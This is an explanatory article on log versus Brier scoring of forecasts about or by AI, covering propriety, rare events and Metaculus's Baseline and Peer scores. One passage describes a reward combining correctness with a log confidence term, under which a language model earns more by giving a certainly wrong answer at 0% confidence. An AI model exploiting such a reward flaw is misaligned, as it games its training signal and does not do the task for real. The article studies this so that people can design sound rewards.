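# Log score versus Brier score in scoring AI forecasts

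## How the two scores work

Forecasting platforms ask people, and increasingly AI systems, how likely an event is, and grade the answers once the outcome is known. They grade with a scoring rule, a formula that takes a probability and an outcome and returns a number. Two scoring rules are widely used, the logarithmic score (log score) and the Brier score. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, bases its scores on the log score. Good Judgment, a company known for its forecasting tournaments, uses the Brier score, and so does ForecastBench, a benchmark of how well AI systems forecast. "AI forecasts" can mean forecasts about AI or forecasts made by AI systems, and the arithmetic is the same for both.

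Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance that one of the large AI developers will stop training new models for good before the end of next year. If this doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.03², or 0.0009, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The log score is the natural logarithm of 0.97, about −0.03, on a scale where 0 is perfect and there is no lower limit. If it does happen, the Brier score is 0.97², or about 0.94, and the log score is ln 0.03, about −3.51. Because the scales differ, the useful comparison is how each rule orders and spaces different forecasts on the same question, rather than the raw scores.

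### Why the obvious rule fails

The simplest way to score a forecast is to use the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so a forecast of 80% earns 0.8 points if the answer is Yes and 0.2 if it is No. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a die roll to show that this rule can reward forecasters for reporting a probability they don't believe. A forecaster who knows the die is fair gives a six a one in six chance, about 17%. Reporting 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while reporting 5% earns 0.80.

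The same incentive to exaggerate applies to forecasts other than 5%. If the true chance is p and the forecaster reports q, the average score is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is a straight line in q, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. *Scoring Rules*, a set of course notes on forecasting by Zhang and Ding, gives the example of someone who thinks snow has a 60% chance and does best by saying 100%. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives some AI development a 3% chance and one who gives it 40% would both report 0%, so the platform would not learn the probabilities it had asked for.

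In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), writing at the US Weather Bureau, described forecasters who were "hedging" or "playing the system" by working out which forecast would score well when they should have been studying the weather. In a 1956 paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy stated in general form the requirement that a score reward honest forecasts. In a letter looking back on that paper, McCarthy (1981) described the task as paying a weatherman so that he reports the probabilities he actually holds. Modern usage follows *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), which calls a rule proper if reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if no other report does as well.

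### The two formulas

For each possible outcome, Brier's original formula squares the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest). It then adds up the squares and averages the totals over all occasions. The score runs from 0 to 2. Brier tried it on ten real rain forecasts, which scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster with no skill who knew that frequency in advance and said 30% every time would have scored 0.42.

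With only two outcomes the two squared gaps are equal, so most users now keep just one of them:

Brier score = (q − x)², where x is 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

This version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25. Some sources still add the squared errors for both outcomes, which doubles the score. Others put a minus sign in front so that higher is better.

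The log score is shorter still:

Log score = ln(probability given to what happened).

The log score goes back to a lecture that the statistician I. J. Good gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951. His *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted in 1992) describes a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and notes its connection with information theory. The score is 0 for a forecaster who gave 100% to the right answer and negative for everyone else. Machine-learning researchers usually flip the sign and call it log loss, where lower is better. Metaculus users found an always negative score unintuitive, which is one reason the site rescales it into its Baseline and Peer scores.

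### Both are strictly proper

The proof takes a line or two of calculus for each rule, and Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking Earthquake Forecasts Using Proper Scoring Rules*, sketch it for both. Let the true chance be p, strictly between 0 and 1, and the report q. The expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

and its derivative with respect to q is 2(q − p). That is negative when q is below p, zero at p and positive above it, so the expected penalty has a single lowest point, at the honest report. The expected log score is

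p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

with derivative (p − q) / (q(1 − q)). This one is positive below p and negative above it, so the expected score has a single highest point, again at q = p.

Following a suggestion from Eric Neyman, Zhang and Ding start from the requirement that honesty be optimal and derive the scores from it. Let f(q) be the score for giving probability q to the outcome that occurred. For honesty to be optimal, the slope of f has to satisfy p·f′(p) = (1 − p)·f′(1 − p). This equation has infinitely many solutions. One is f′(p) = 1 − p, which makes both sides p(1 − p) and leads to the Brier score, up to scale and sign. Another is f′(p) = 1/p, which makes both sides 1 and leads to the logarithm.

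The table gives the average score under each rule, over the die's six faces, for the three reports in Metaculus's example. The Brier scores are an addition to that example.

| Reported chance of a six | Naive score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.153 | −0.54 |
| 17% (honest) | 0.72 | 0.139 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | 0.157 | −0.50 |

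(Metaculus gives −0.51 in the last cell because of a small error in the logarithm of 0.7.) The honest report scores best under both proper rules. Of the two wrong answers, 5% scores better under the Brier rule and 30% scores better under the log rule.

### What an error costs

The disagreement comes from how each rule prices a mistake. Subtract the expected score of the honest report from that of some other report, and what remains is the expected cost of reporting q when the chance is p:

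Brier: (q − p)²

Log: p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. For the die, the Brier penalty is 0.014 for reporting 5% and 0.018 for reporting 30%, because 30% is slightly further from one in six. The log penalties are 0.091 and 0.047, respectively. The Brier penalty depends only on the size of the gap, while the log penalty also depends on where the gap is on the scale. For small errors, the log penalty is roughly (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so the same gap produces a larger penalty as p approaches 0% or 100%.

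Both formulas give zero penalty to the honest report and a positive penalty to every other, which is all propriety requires, so propriety cannot settle which rule to use. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) points out that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities scores best under any proper rule in the long run, but that different rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Since all real forecasters are imperfect, the choice of rule can still matter however many questions are scored.

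*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) provides some evidence of this from an experiment that trained versions of a language model with different scoring rules as the reward, then tested them on 965 questions kept out of training. The Brier-trained and log-trained models each had the best result on the score used to train them. The log-trained model also had the lowest calibration error, meaning that its stated percentages came closest to the observed frequencies, while the Brier-trained model was best at separating questions that resolved Yes from those that resolved No. The training runs also differed in how much text the models generated, so the reward may not fully explain these results.

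### A penalty with a ceiling and one without

The Brier penalty for a forecast cannot exceed 1, while the log loss has no upper limit. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to fast decision models, gives the example of a 99% forecast that turns out wrong, for which the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log loss is 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty rises only to 0.998, while the log loss rises to 6.9. At 100%, the log loss is infinite, and the average stays infinite however many good forecasts follow.

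Whether the log score's infinite penalty is a defect depends on what the score is for. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, defends it with the example of a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong outcome and can no longer play. The analogy is exact if the gambler bets to maximise the long-run growth of their money, because the gap between their log score and the bookmaker's then equals the logarithm of the factor by which their money has grown. MacKay's own department, mathematics at the University of York, has run football prediction tournaments for years and switched from the Brier score to the log score after 2014. Some players then put 100% on a single outcome towards the end, were wrong, and finished on minus infinity.

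Anyone who pays people by the log score, or trains a model on it, has to limit its infinite penalty. According to Decision Science News, Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.001 as 0.001 when he worked out the penalty in a 1971 study, because he couldn't collect an infinite fine from volunteers. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasting agents, proves with a short counterexample that a rule with this kind of floor is no longer proper. Suppose the true chance of Yes is 0.05%, below the floor of 0.1%. If Yes happens, a report of 0% and an honest report of 0.05% receive the same penalty. If No happens, the 0% report scores a perfect 0 and the honest one scores slightly worse. Reporting 0% is therefore better on average, though only by about 0.0005 a question. It also remains better when the true chance is above the floor, up to about 0.27%. In that range an honest report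 scores better than 0% if Yes happens, but Yes is too rare to make up for the small loss on every No.

Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes/no questions, a limit the Brier score does not need. A forecaster whose belief falls within that range still gets the best expected score by reporting it, but one who thinks the chance is 0.01% cannot report that.

The ceiling also matters when a score is one part of a larger reward. Developers who want a language model to answer questions and state its confidence may give it a point for a correct answer and add a scoring rule for the confidence. If the model states its confidence p honestly, the expected total with the Brier score is p², so a likelier answer always earns more. With the log score, a likelier answer can earn less. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average, while an answer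 that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0%, earns 0, so the model would do better to give the wrong answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) identifies this problem and explains that the log term can outweigh the bonus for being correct.

### Three or more outcomes

The scores differ in a second way when a question has three or more possible outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecaster divided the remaining probability among the other outcomes. This difference doesn't arise on yes/no questions, because the probability of Yes fixes the probability of No.

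MacKay illustrates this with an imaginary match between Brazil and Ghana, which Brazil wins. One forecaster gave 50% to a Brazil win, 50% to a draw and 0% to a loss. Another gave 50%, 30% and 20%. Both get a log score of −0.69. Their Brier scores, which MacKay halves to keep them between 0 and 1, are 0.25 and 0.19, so the second forecaster does better. This is because the Brier score squares the probabilities given to the outcomes that didn't happen, and 0.5² is 0.25, while 0.3² and 0.2² add up to only 0.13. A third forecaster, who gave 55% to a win and 45% to a draw, gets a Brier score of 0.20, which is worse than the second forecaster's, but ranks above the second on the log score for having given Brazil the better chance.

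MacKay thinks it unfair to grade people on the probabilities they gave to things that did not happen, and the log score is the only proper rule that avoids this when there are more than two outcomes. The objection is reasonable, but the Brier score is still proper, because a forecaster does best on average by reporting every probability honestly. The probabilities given to the losing options can change the Brier score a lot on a question with many options, such as which company will lead an AI ranking at the end of the year. Two forecasters who both gave the eventual leader 40% would tie on the log score. If one put the remaining 60% on a single rival and the other split it evenly among three, their Brier scores would be 0.36 and 0.24.

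### Numbers and dates

Many questions about AI are about when something will happen or how high a benchmark score will go. For these, the forecaster gives a probability curve over the possible answers. Any exact value has zero probability, so the log score is ln f(y), where f(y) is the curve's height, or density, at the value y that occurred. A density can be greater than 1, so this version of the log score can be positive. Metaculus adds a uniform layer of 0.01 to every curve to prevent extreme scores. If the outcome falls outside the question's range, Metaculus scores the forecast as a yes/no question about whether the value would fall there.

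The Brier score's counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a date question, imagine asking of every possible date whether the event will have happened by then. The forecaster's curve implies a probability for each of these yes/no questions, each has a Brier score, and the CRPS adds them all up:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the event has happened by date x, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if it has and 0 if it has not. The score is in the question's units, in this case years, and lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that if the forecaster names a single date with certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that date and the true one.

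Unlike the log score, the CRPS depends on how far the forecast probability lies from the date the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster spreads the probability evenly over the four years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030. The log score is ln 0.25, or −1.39, whenever the event occurs in that period. The CRPS is 0.33 years if the event occurs in the exact middle of the period and 0.90 if it occurs in the middle of 2027. If a second forecaster was certain of January 1, 2028, and the event occurs in the middle of 2027, that forecast is only six months off and gets a CRPS of 0.5, which is lower, and therefore better, than the even spread's. Its unadjusted log score is minus infinity.

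## What each score rewards on low-probability questions

Suppose a platform asks many questions about unlikely AI events, such as whether thieves will steal a particular developer's model this quarter, and each event has a true chance of 1%. Forecaster A always says 0.1%, and forecaster B always says 3%. A is too low by a factor of ten and B is too high by a factor of three, but A is closer in percentage points (0.9 points off, against 2 for B). A does better under the Brier score, and B does better under the log score.

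| | A (says 0.1%) | B (says 3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if No (lower is better) | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| Brier score if Yes | 0.998 | 0.941 |
| Log score if No (higher is better) | −0.001 | −0.030 |
| Log score if Yes | −6.91 | −3.51 |
| Expected Brier cost, compared with saying 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0004 |
| Expected log cost, compared with saying 1% | 0.0141 | 0.0092 |

Under both rules, A gains a little on B with every No and loses a lot with every Yes. One Yes cancels the lead A builds up over about 64 Nos under the Brier score and about 115 under the log score. The break-even frequency, which is how often the event must happen for the two forecasters to tie, is therefore 1.55% under the Brier score and about 0.86% under the log score. The true chance of 1% lies between the two, so on average the Brier score puts A ahead and the log score puts B ahead, and asking more questions will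 not remove the disagreement. If the true chance were 0.5%, both rules would put A ahead, and at 2% both would put B ahead.

### Whose decisions each score counts

The disagreement makes more sense in light of the decisions people make using the forecasts. For example, a company might be able to buy a security upgrade that prevents a $1 billion loss. If the upgrade costs $5 million, it is worth buying whenever the chance of the loss is above 0.5%. At the true chance of 1%, it saves $10 million on average. A company that trusts B will buy it, while one that trusts A won't and will be $5 million worse off on average. If the upgrade costs $20 million, the threshold is 2%, and the company that trusts B wastes $10 million on average by buying it.

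A's error therefore hurts people whose threshold for acting is between 0.1% and 1%, and B's hurts those with a threshold between 1% and 3%. Everyone else would make the same decision with either forecast.

Each scoring rule is a weighted sum of these losses over all possible thresholds. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) traces this result to a 1966 paper by Shuford and colleagues. The Brier score gives every threshold c the same weight, while the log score gives it a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). An appendix to *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) shows how the sum works. If the answer is No, a forecast of x has led everyone with a threshold below x to pay for a precaution they didn't need, at a cost proportional to c. Adding up 2c over thresholds from 0 to x gives x², the Brier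 score for a No. With the log score's weights, adding up 1/(1 − c) over the same range gives −ln(1 − x), the log loss for a No.

The Brier score gives thresholds from 0.1% to 1% about 1/90 as much weight as thresholds from 10% to 90%, while the log score gives them about half as much. The log score therefore suits people who may need to decide on precautions that cost very little compared with the damage they prevent. The Brier score mostly measures how useful a forecast is for decisions where the cost and the damage are similar in size. Plain accuracy, the share of questions on which the forecaster was on the right side of 50%, counts only the 50% threshold, and A and B would tie on it.

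Neither set of weights necessarily matches the decisions people face. Medical statisticians have complained that the Brier score counts thresholds no doctor would use, and Flores and colleagues respond with versions of both scores that average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%. For rare AI events, the range might be 0.1% to 5%. However, forecasts beyond the same end of the range get the same score. With a range of 0.1% to 5%, a forecast of 20% would score the same as one of 60%, so the rule would be proper but not strictly proper.

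### The case against the Brier score

Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should stop using the score. In his example, an event has a true chance of one in ten, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 25%. The Brier score ranks the first forecaster higher, even though that forecaster calls a one-in-ten event impossible. Jewson calls the 0% forecast "a disaster" and the 25% forecast "not so bad". He gets the same ranking for an event with a chance of one in 1,000 and forecasts of 0% and 0.25%, and says the problem becomes more striking as events become rarer.

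Jewson would compare forecasters by the probability each gave to the full set of outcomes, which produces the same ranking as the log score. This ranks the 25% forecaster above the 0% forecaster only if the event happens at least once, though Jewson says it does so in every sample. If the event never happens, the 0% forecaster gets a perfect score under both the log and Brier scores. In 1,000 questions about independent one-in-1,000 events, there is a 37% chance that none of the events happens.

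Serafini and colleagues state the general rule behind Jewson's examples. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 0% has a better expected score than any forecast above twice the true chance, as long as the true chance is below 50%. In the example of A and B, someone who says that theft is impossible beats B and everyone else who says more than 2%. Serafini and colleagues also simulated earthquakes in almost 9,000 areas of Italy, treating the probabilities in a published forecast as the true ones. A forecast that divided all the true probabilities by 1,000 did better on the Brier score than one that multiplied them by four, but worse on the log score. They suggest the log score for forecasts that trigger alarms, because overconfidence could then lead to deaths, and think the Brier score may be suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

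Jewson's argument openly appeals to intuition, and a defender of the Brier score can reply that the 25% forecast misleads people over a wider range of thresholds than the 0% forecast does. If the true chance is 10%, the 0% forecast leads to the wrong decision for thresholds below 10%, while the 25% forecast does so for thresholds between 10% and 25%. This reply is much less convincing when the precautions are cheap and the possible damage is enormous.

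A second objection applies to tests that mix rare events with more even questions, as tests of AI forecasters often do. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 coin-toss questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% chance. One system predicts all the rare events perfectly but says 50% on every coin toss, so its average Brier score is 0.125. Another says 5% for every rare event but improves its score on the coin tosses from 0.25 to 0.15. Its average is about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. Always saying 5% already scores 0.0475 on the rare events, so perfect knowledge of them can improve the score on those questions by only 0.0475, less than half the second system's improvement on the coin tosses.

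The log score narrows this gap but does not close it. If the second system gets its 0.15 from well-calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, its average log loss is 0.338, compared with 0.347 for the first system. More generally, a perfect forecaster can improve only 1/25 as much on an event with a 1% chance as on a coin toss under the Brier score, and about 1/12 as much under the log score.

### The case against the log score

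Because the log score's penalties are so large, a few events can decide a ranking. A missed event gives A a log penalty of 6.9 points, as much as ten coin tosses forecast at 50%, whereas A's Brier penalty equals that of only four such tosses. If the platform asks 20 of these questions a year, one Yes cancels the lead over B that A built over almost six years of correct Nos, compared with about three years under the Brier score. An overconfident forecaster may deserve the log penalty, but rare events sometimes happen to forecasters who gave them the right probability.

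The penalty is harder to defend when the platform has resolved a question wrongly. Paleka and colleagues point to disputed resolutions on Polymarket, a prediction market, and to error rates of 1–5% in a set of computer-generated questions that an AI search tool had resolved. They show that, with such errors, a forecaster can get a better log score by keeping all forecasts away from 0% and 100% than by reporting the true probabilities. If 1% of resolutions are wrong, in either direction, events with a true chance of 0.1% will resolve Yes about 1.1% of the time. On those questions, a forecaster who says 0.1% will score about 0.016 points worse per question, on average, than one who never goes below 1%.

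The Brier score has the same problem, since any proper rule rewards forecasting what the platform will record rather than what will happen. With 1% of resolutions wrong, A and B's events resolve Yes almost 2% of the time. That is above both break-even frequencies, so B scores better under either rule. But the Brier score limits how much one wrong resolution can hurt a forecaster, and an honest forecast of 0.1% loses only about 0.0001 per question.

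The third complaint is that the log score favours cautious forecasts. Machete (2012) proves in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* that if two forecasts are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% has the better expected log score, while their expected Brier scores are equal. If the true chance is 1%, the Brier score on average penalises forecasts of 0.5% and 1.5% equally for the error, but the log score penalises 0.5% about twice as much. The more cautious forecast can have the better expected log score even when it is further from the true chance, as B's is.

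A platform that picks its best forecasters by log score will therefore tend to pick people who overestimate rare events over people who underestimate them by the same number of percentage points. Forecasters still have no reason to exaggerate, because the log score is proper. Whether favoring overestimates is a fault depends on which mistake is worse. Machete recommends the log score for forecasts of drought in the UK, because water companies that underestimate the risk may run short. For extreme inflation, where an overestimate could set off panic buying, he recommends a third proper rule, the spherical score, which favors underestimates over equally large overestimates.

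### How many questions it takes

Even where the two rules disagree in theory, luck may decide which forecaster comes out ahead. Suppose there are 100 independent questions, each about an event with a 1% chance of happening. A wins under both rules if no event happens (a 37% chance), and B wins under both if two or more happen (a 26% chance). The rules disagree only if exactly one event happens (about a 37% chance).

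To separate A from B by two standard errors, a platform would need roughly 1,300 independent questions under the Brier score and 20,000 under the log score. This might seem to show that the log score is much noisier, but the number depends on how far the true chance is from the break-even frequency:

Questions needed ≈ 4p(1 − p) / (p − break-even frequency)²

The true chance of 1% is closer to the log score's break-even frequency of 0.86% than to the Brier score's 1.55%. If the true chance were 2%, the log score would need about 600 questions and the Brier score about 3,900. When each forecaster gives the same number on every question, the results affect either score only through how many events happened. Real questions about AI would also need larger samples, because many depend on the same few developments and so aren't independent.

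Serafini and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 10,000 areas, each with the same chance of an earthquake, and forecasts of 0.1% and 0.033%. They declared a winner only if a confidence interval for the difference in scores excluded zero. The lower forecast won under both rules if there were fewer than two earthquakes. The higher one won if there were more than 12 under the Brier score, or more than 11 under the log score. When 0.1% was the true chance, that forecast won 21% of the time under the Brier score and 30% under the log score. In almost all other cases neither forecast won, even with 10,000 observations. The break-even points are close, at 6.7 earthquakes for the Brier score and 6.1 for the log score, because the two forecasts differ only by a factor of three, whereas A and B differ by a factor of 30.

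Rankings of real forecasters can change more than this. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, compared ten people who answered the same 21 yes/no questions about world events. The correlation between their Brier and log rankings was 0.15, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One person who often gave extreme forecasts came third on the Brier score and last on the log score, and another rose from fourth on the Brier score to first on the log score. Earlier studies had usually found that the two rules produce similar rankings, and ten people are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

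In a larger comparison, Merkle and Steyvers checked how many of 624 forecasters did worse than the group's average forecast. Under the Brier score, 519 (83%) did, and the share was about the same under the log score. Under another strictly proper rule, which put most of its weight on low thresholds, the number fell to 333 (53%). A Yes on these questions meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict. The group's average did well when nothing changed but included some bad forecasts when something did, and neither standard score made this obvious. The log score puts a lot of weight on thresholds near 0%, but just as much on those near 100%.

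### The dispute over tail risks

The choice of score is part of a wider dispute about whether we can learn anything useful about catastrophes from forecasting tournaments. The risk theorist Nassim Taleb and his co-authors called the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on superforecasters, the forecasters picked as most accurate in Good Judgment's tournaments, a "masquerade" that used sports-like contests to assess extreme risks. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the US intelligence agencies sponsoring the tournaments wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and that assessing extreme risks was never the goal. Experts therefore chose questions about events they gave a 10% to 90% chance, to avoid questions that were hopelessly hard or trivially easy.

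The Brier score was a reasonable match for these questions, since 80% of its weight is on thresholds in that range. But this also means that success in the tournaments is weak evidence of skill at telling a 1% risk from a 0.1% one. Tetlock and colleagues largely accept this. They say nobody has tested whether their methods for selecting and training forecasters work for extreme risks, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefits to shrink as events become rarer. They also agree that such risks call for different measures, and name the log score as one that severely punishes forecasters for giving tiny probabilities to events that then happen.

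Their main counterargument is that society can't ignore probabilities. It lacks the resources to guard against every catastrophe that someone can imagine, so anyone who says which ones deserve precautions is already roughly judging how likely they are. This is a good reason to try to improve such judgments, but it doesn't show that tournaments can improve them.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends that tournaments about threats to humanity's survival, including AI, switch from the Brier score to log-based rules, which are more sensitive to differences between small probabilities. It also counts the log score's infinite penalty for false certainty as an advantage. Because people find tiny probabilities hard to state, it suggests letting forecasters name the outcome, such as a number of deaths, that they think has a 1% or 0.1% chance. It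 also suggests breaking unlikely chains of events into steps, each more likely than the whole chain.

Some researchers want to go further and penalise underestimates of existential risk more than overestimates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock reject this because they think it would confuse forecasters and damage the field's credibility. They want the tournament to produce unbiased probabilities, and policymakers to decide afterwards how much caution those probabilities justify. They describe proper scoring rules as treating overestimates and underestimates alike, but Machete proved that the log score, which they recommend, does not do this, although the Brier score does. Merkle and Steyvers used a rule that favours caution much more than the log score does and still rewards honest forecasts, so giving more weight to missed catastrophes would not require an improper rule.

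No scoring rule can help much with questions that won't resolve for decades. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent four months discussing existential risks. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run risks from AI, and neither group changed the other's views much. The people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, where scoring would soon have shown whether they were right.

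## Metaculus's 2023 scores and the incentives they create

When Metaculus rebuilt its scoring system in November 2023, it kept the log score but changed how it turns log scores into the numbers people compete on. The site's main score, Metaculus Points, had combined a comparison with chance and a comparison with other forecasters, and had given extra weight to some questions depending on how many people answered them. Tournaments had used the Relative score, which compared each forecast with the median of everyone else's. Metaculus replaced both with a Baseline score, which compares a forecast with chance, and a Peer score, which compares it with other people's forecasts.

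In its notes on the trade-offs, Metaculus says it prefers the log score to the Brier score because the log score is more sensitive at probabilities below 10% or above 90%, and forecasting consequential tail events is one of its main goals. It gives no data comparing the two rules on its own questions.

The case against the Relative score was more practical. The Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight, is very hard to beat, so most people had negative Relative scores. This demoralised many of them and put them off tournaments. Peer scores average zero on every question. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the Community Prediction's average Peer score as 14.8, so a forecaster who merely matches it now scores well above zero. The change also left Metaculus free to improve how it combines forecasts, which would have lowered people's Relative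 scores.

### The Baseline score

Metaculus wanted a forecast of 50% on a yes/no question to score 0 and a perfect forecast to score 100. Take a score of the form a + b ln p, where p is the probability given to what happened. At p = 1 the logarithm is 0, so a must be 100. At p = 0.5 the total must be 0, so b is 100/ln 2. The result is

Baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p).

Each halving of the probability assigned to the actual outcome lowers the score by another 100 points. A forecast of 80% scores 100 × (1 − 0.322), or +68, if the event happens and 100 × (1 − 2.322), or −132, if it doesn't. The lowest probability Metaculus accepts, 0.1%, scores 100 × (1 − 9.966), or −897, if the event happens. All three scores match the values Metaculus publishes. Scaling and shifting the log score doesn't change which forecast has the highest expected score, so someone who believes the probability is 80%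 expects +28 from forecasting 80%, +21 from forecasting 90% and −34 from forecasting 99%.

On a question with N options, the logarithm has base N, so that equal probabilities still score 0. The worst possible score on an eight-option question is therefore −232, and the same loss in log score lowers the score by only a third as many points as on a yes/no question.

The Baseline leaderboard adds up a forecaster's scores, which favours people who answer many easy questions. A forecaster who gives each of ten unlikely events a 3% chance earns about 956 points if none of them happens, and one who gives each a 1% chance earns about 986. Answering one more such question adds about 96 points, more than three times that 30-point difference.

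### The Peer score

The Peer score subtracts the average log score of the other forecasters from one's own and multiplies by 100:

Peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of the others' ln p).

Suppose three people give a 1%, 3% and 10% chance that an AI company will go bankrupt this year. If it doesn't, the middle forecaster's log score is −0.030 and the other two average −0.058, so the middle forecaster's Peer score is +2.7.

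| Forecast | Peer score if No | Peer score if Yes | Average if the true chance is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +5.8 | −170 | +0.5 |
| 3% | +2.7 | −5 | +2.5 |
| 10% | −8.5 | +175 | −3.0 |

The honest forecast does best on average against any rivals, because a forecaster can't change the amount Metaculus subtracts and can only maximise their own log score. The middle forecaster would lose an average of 1.3 points by saying 1% instead, and 3.7 points by saying 10%.

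Each column adds up to zero, so a positive Peer score only means that a forecaster did better than the others on that question. The person who says 1% is too low by a factor of three but still averages above zero because the 10% forecaster scores worse. A single Yes would cancel what that person had gained from about 29 Nos.

Because the Peer score averages over everyone, one terrible forecast raises everyone else's score. If 50 people forecast 3%, an extra account forecasts 99%, and the question resolves No, each of the 50 scores about 9 points more than they would have without the extra account. The old Relative score used the median, which the extra account would not have changed. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) warns that a forecaster could use puppet accounts to exploit comparative scores in this way. Metaculus credits Nuño Sempere with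 first suggesting the idea behind Peer scores.

### The 0.1% limit

The limits of 0.1% and 99.9% keep Peer scores on yes/no questions between −691 and +691. They also prevent forecasters from distinguishing a one-in-1,000 risk from a one-in-a-million risk. This hardly affects rankings, since a forecaster who has to say 0.1% when the true chance is 0.01% loses only 0.07 Peer points on average. But it makes the forecasts less useful to people choosing precautions against catastrophes.

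Within the limits, lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% gains 1.3 Baseline points if the event doesn't happen and loses 332 if it does. The change raises the expected score only when the true chance is below about 0.39%.

### Timing and small samples

Metaculus averages each score over the time a question is open. *New scoring system* (2016) explained that this rewards people for forecasting early and for being right as long as possible, but gives last-minute forecasts very little effect. In one of Metaculus's current examples, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no prediction on day one, predicts 40% on day two and 70% on day three, keeps that forecast on day four, and raises it to 80% on day five. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, so the forecaster's score is the average, +27.

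Averaging creates a problem when a question can resolve Yes early but can resolve No only at the end. Suppose a question runs for 100 days, and there is a 10% chance that a developer will release a model on day ten and no chance of a later release. If Metaculus averaged only over the days before the answer was known, the first ten days would determine the whole score after a Yes but a tenth of it after a No. The best opening forecast would then be 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 53%, even for someone who knew the chance was 10%.

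To prevent this, Metaculus gives a score of zero for each day between an early resolution and the scheduled close. The first ten days then count for a tenth of the score either way, and 10% is again the best forecast. However, people can score very few points for being right. If a ten-year question about an AI milestone resolves Yes after one year, someone who said 80% from the start gets about +7 instead of +68.

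Time-averaging also rewards people for keeping their forecasts up to date, so a forecaster with good judgement and little free time can score badly. Metaculus acknowledges this and has suggested leaderboards based on forecasts at a single moment, such as when a tenth of the question's life has passed. It already calculates spot scores, which use only the forecast standing at a set time, usually when the Community Prediction becomes visible.

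The Peer leaderboard ranks people by their average score. When Metaculus tried a plain average, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. It then tried requiring 30 questions, but the winners had answered barely more than 30. It settled on giving anyone with fewer than 40 questions enough imaginary ones, each scored zero, to reach 40. A forecaster who averages +60 on five questions therefore gets 7.5 and ranks below one who averages +15 on 40.

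This works less well for rare events, since all 40 questions may well resolve No, which favours whoever gave the lowest forecasts.

### Copying, skipping and keeping quiet

A proper score gives forecasters a reason to be honest on the questions they answer, but they can still choose which questions to answer and enter someone else's opinion as their own. One easy strategy is to copy the Community Prediction on every question. In 2021, when Metaculus Points were still the main score, Sempere and Lawsen reported that one of them, a top-50 forecaster, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within a few months this way. They also found that at least one of the top ten forecasters did worse per question than the Community Prediction. They argue that copying makes the Community Prediction slower to react to news, because the copies keep old opinions in the average.

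The new scores don't remove this incentive. The Baseline leaderboard still rewards forecasting on many questions, and the Community Prediction has ranked in the site's top ten in every two-year period since 2016. Metaculus mainly responds by hiding the Community Prediction when a question opens. But it usually stays hidden for only two or three days, less than 1% of a year-long question. Because scores are averaged over time, a forecaster who waits to copy it loses almost nothing. A proposed leaderboard that counts only the last forecast before the Community Prediction appears would solve the problem more directly.

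On the Peer leaderboard, a forecaster with 40 answers benefits from skipping any question likely to lower their average. Many low-probability questions are like this. In the earlier example of model thefts with a true chance of 1%, suppose all the rivals say 3%. A forecaster who knows the true chance gains only 0.9 Peer points per question on average, so anyone who usually earns +20 does better to skip them. This works against Metaculus's aim of getting good forecasts of tail events.

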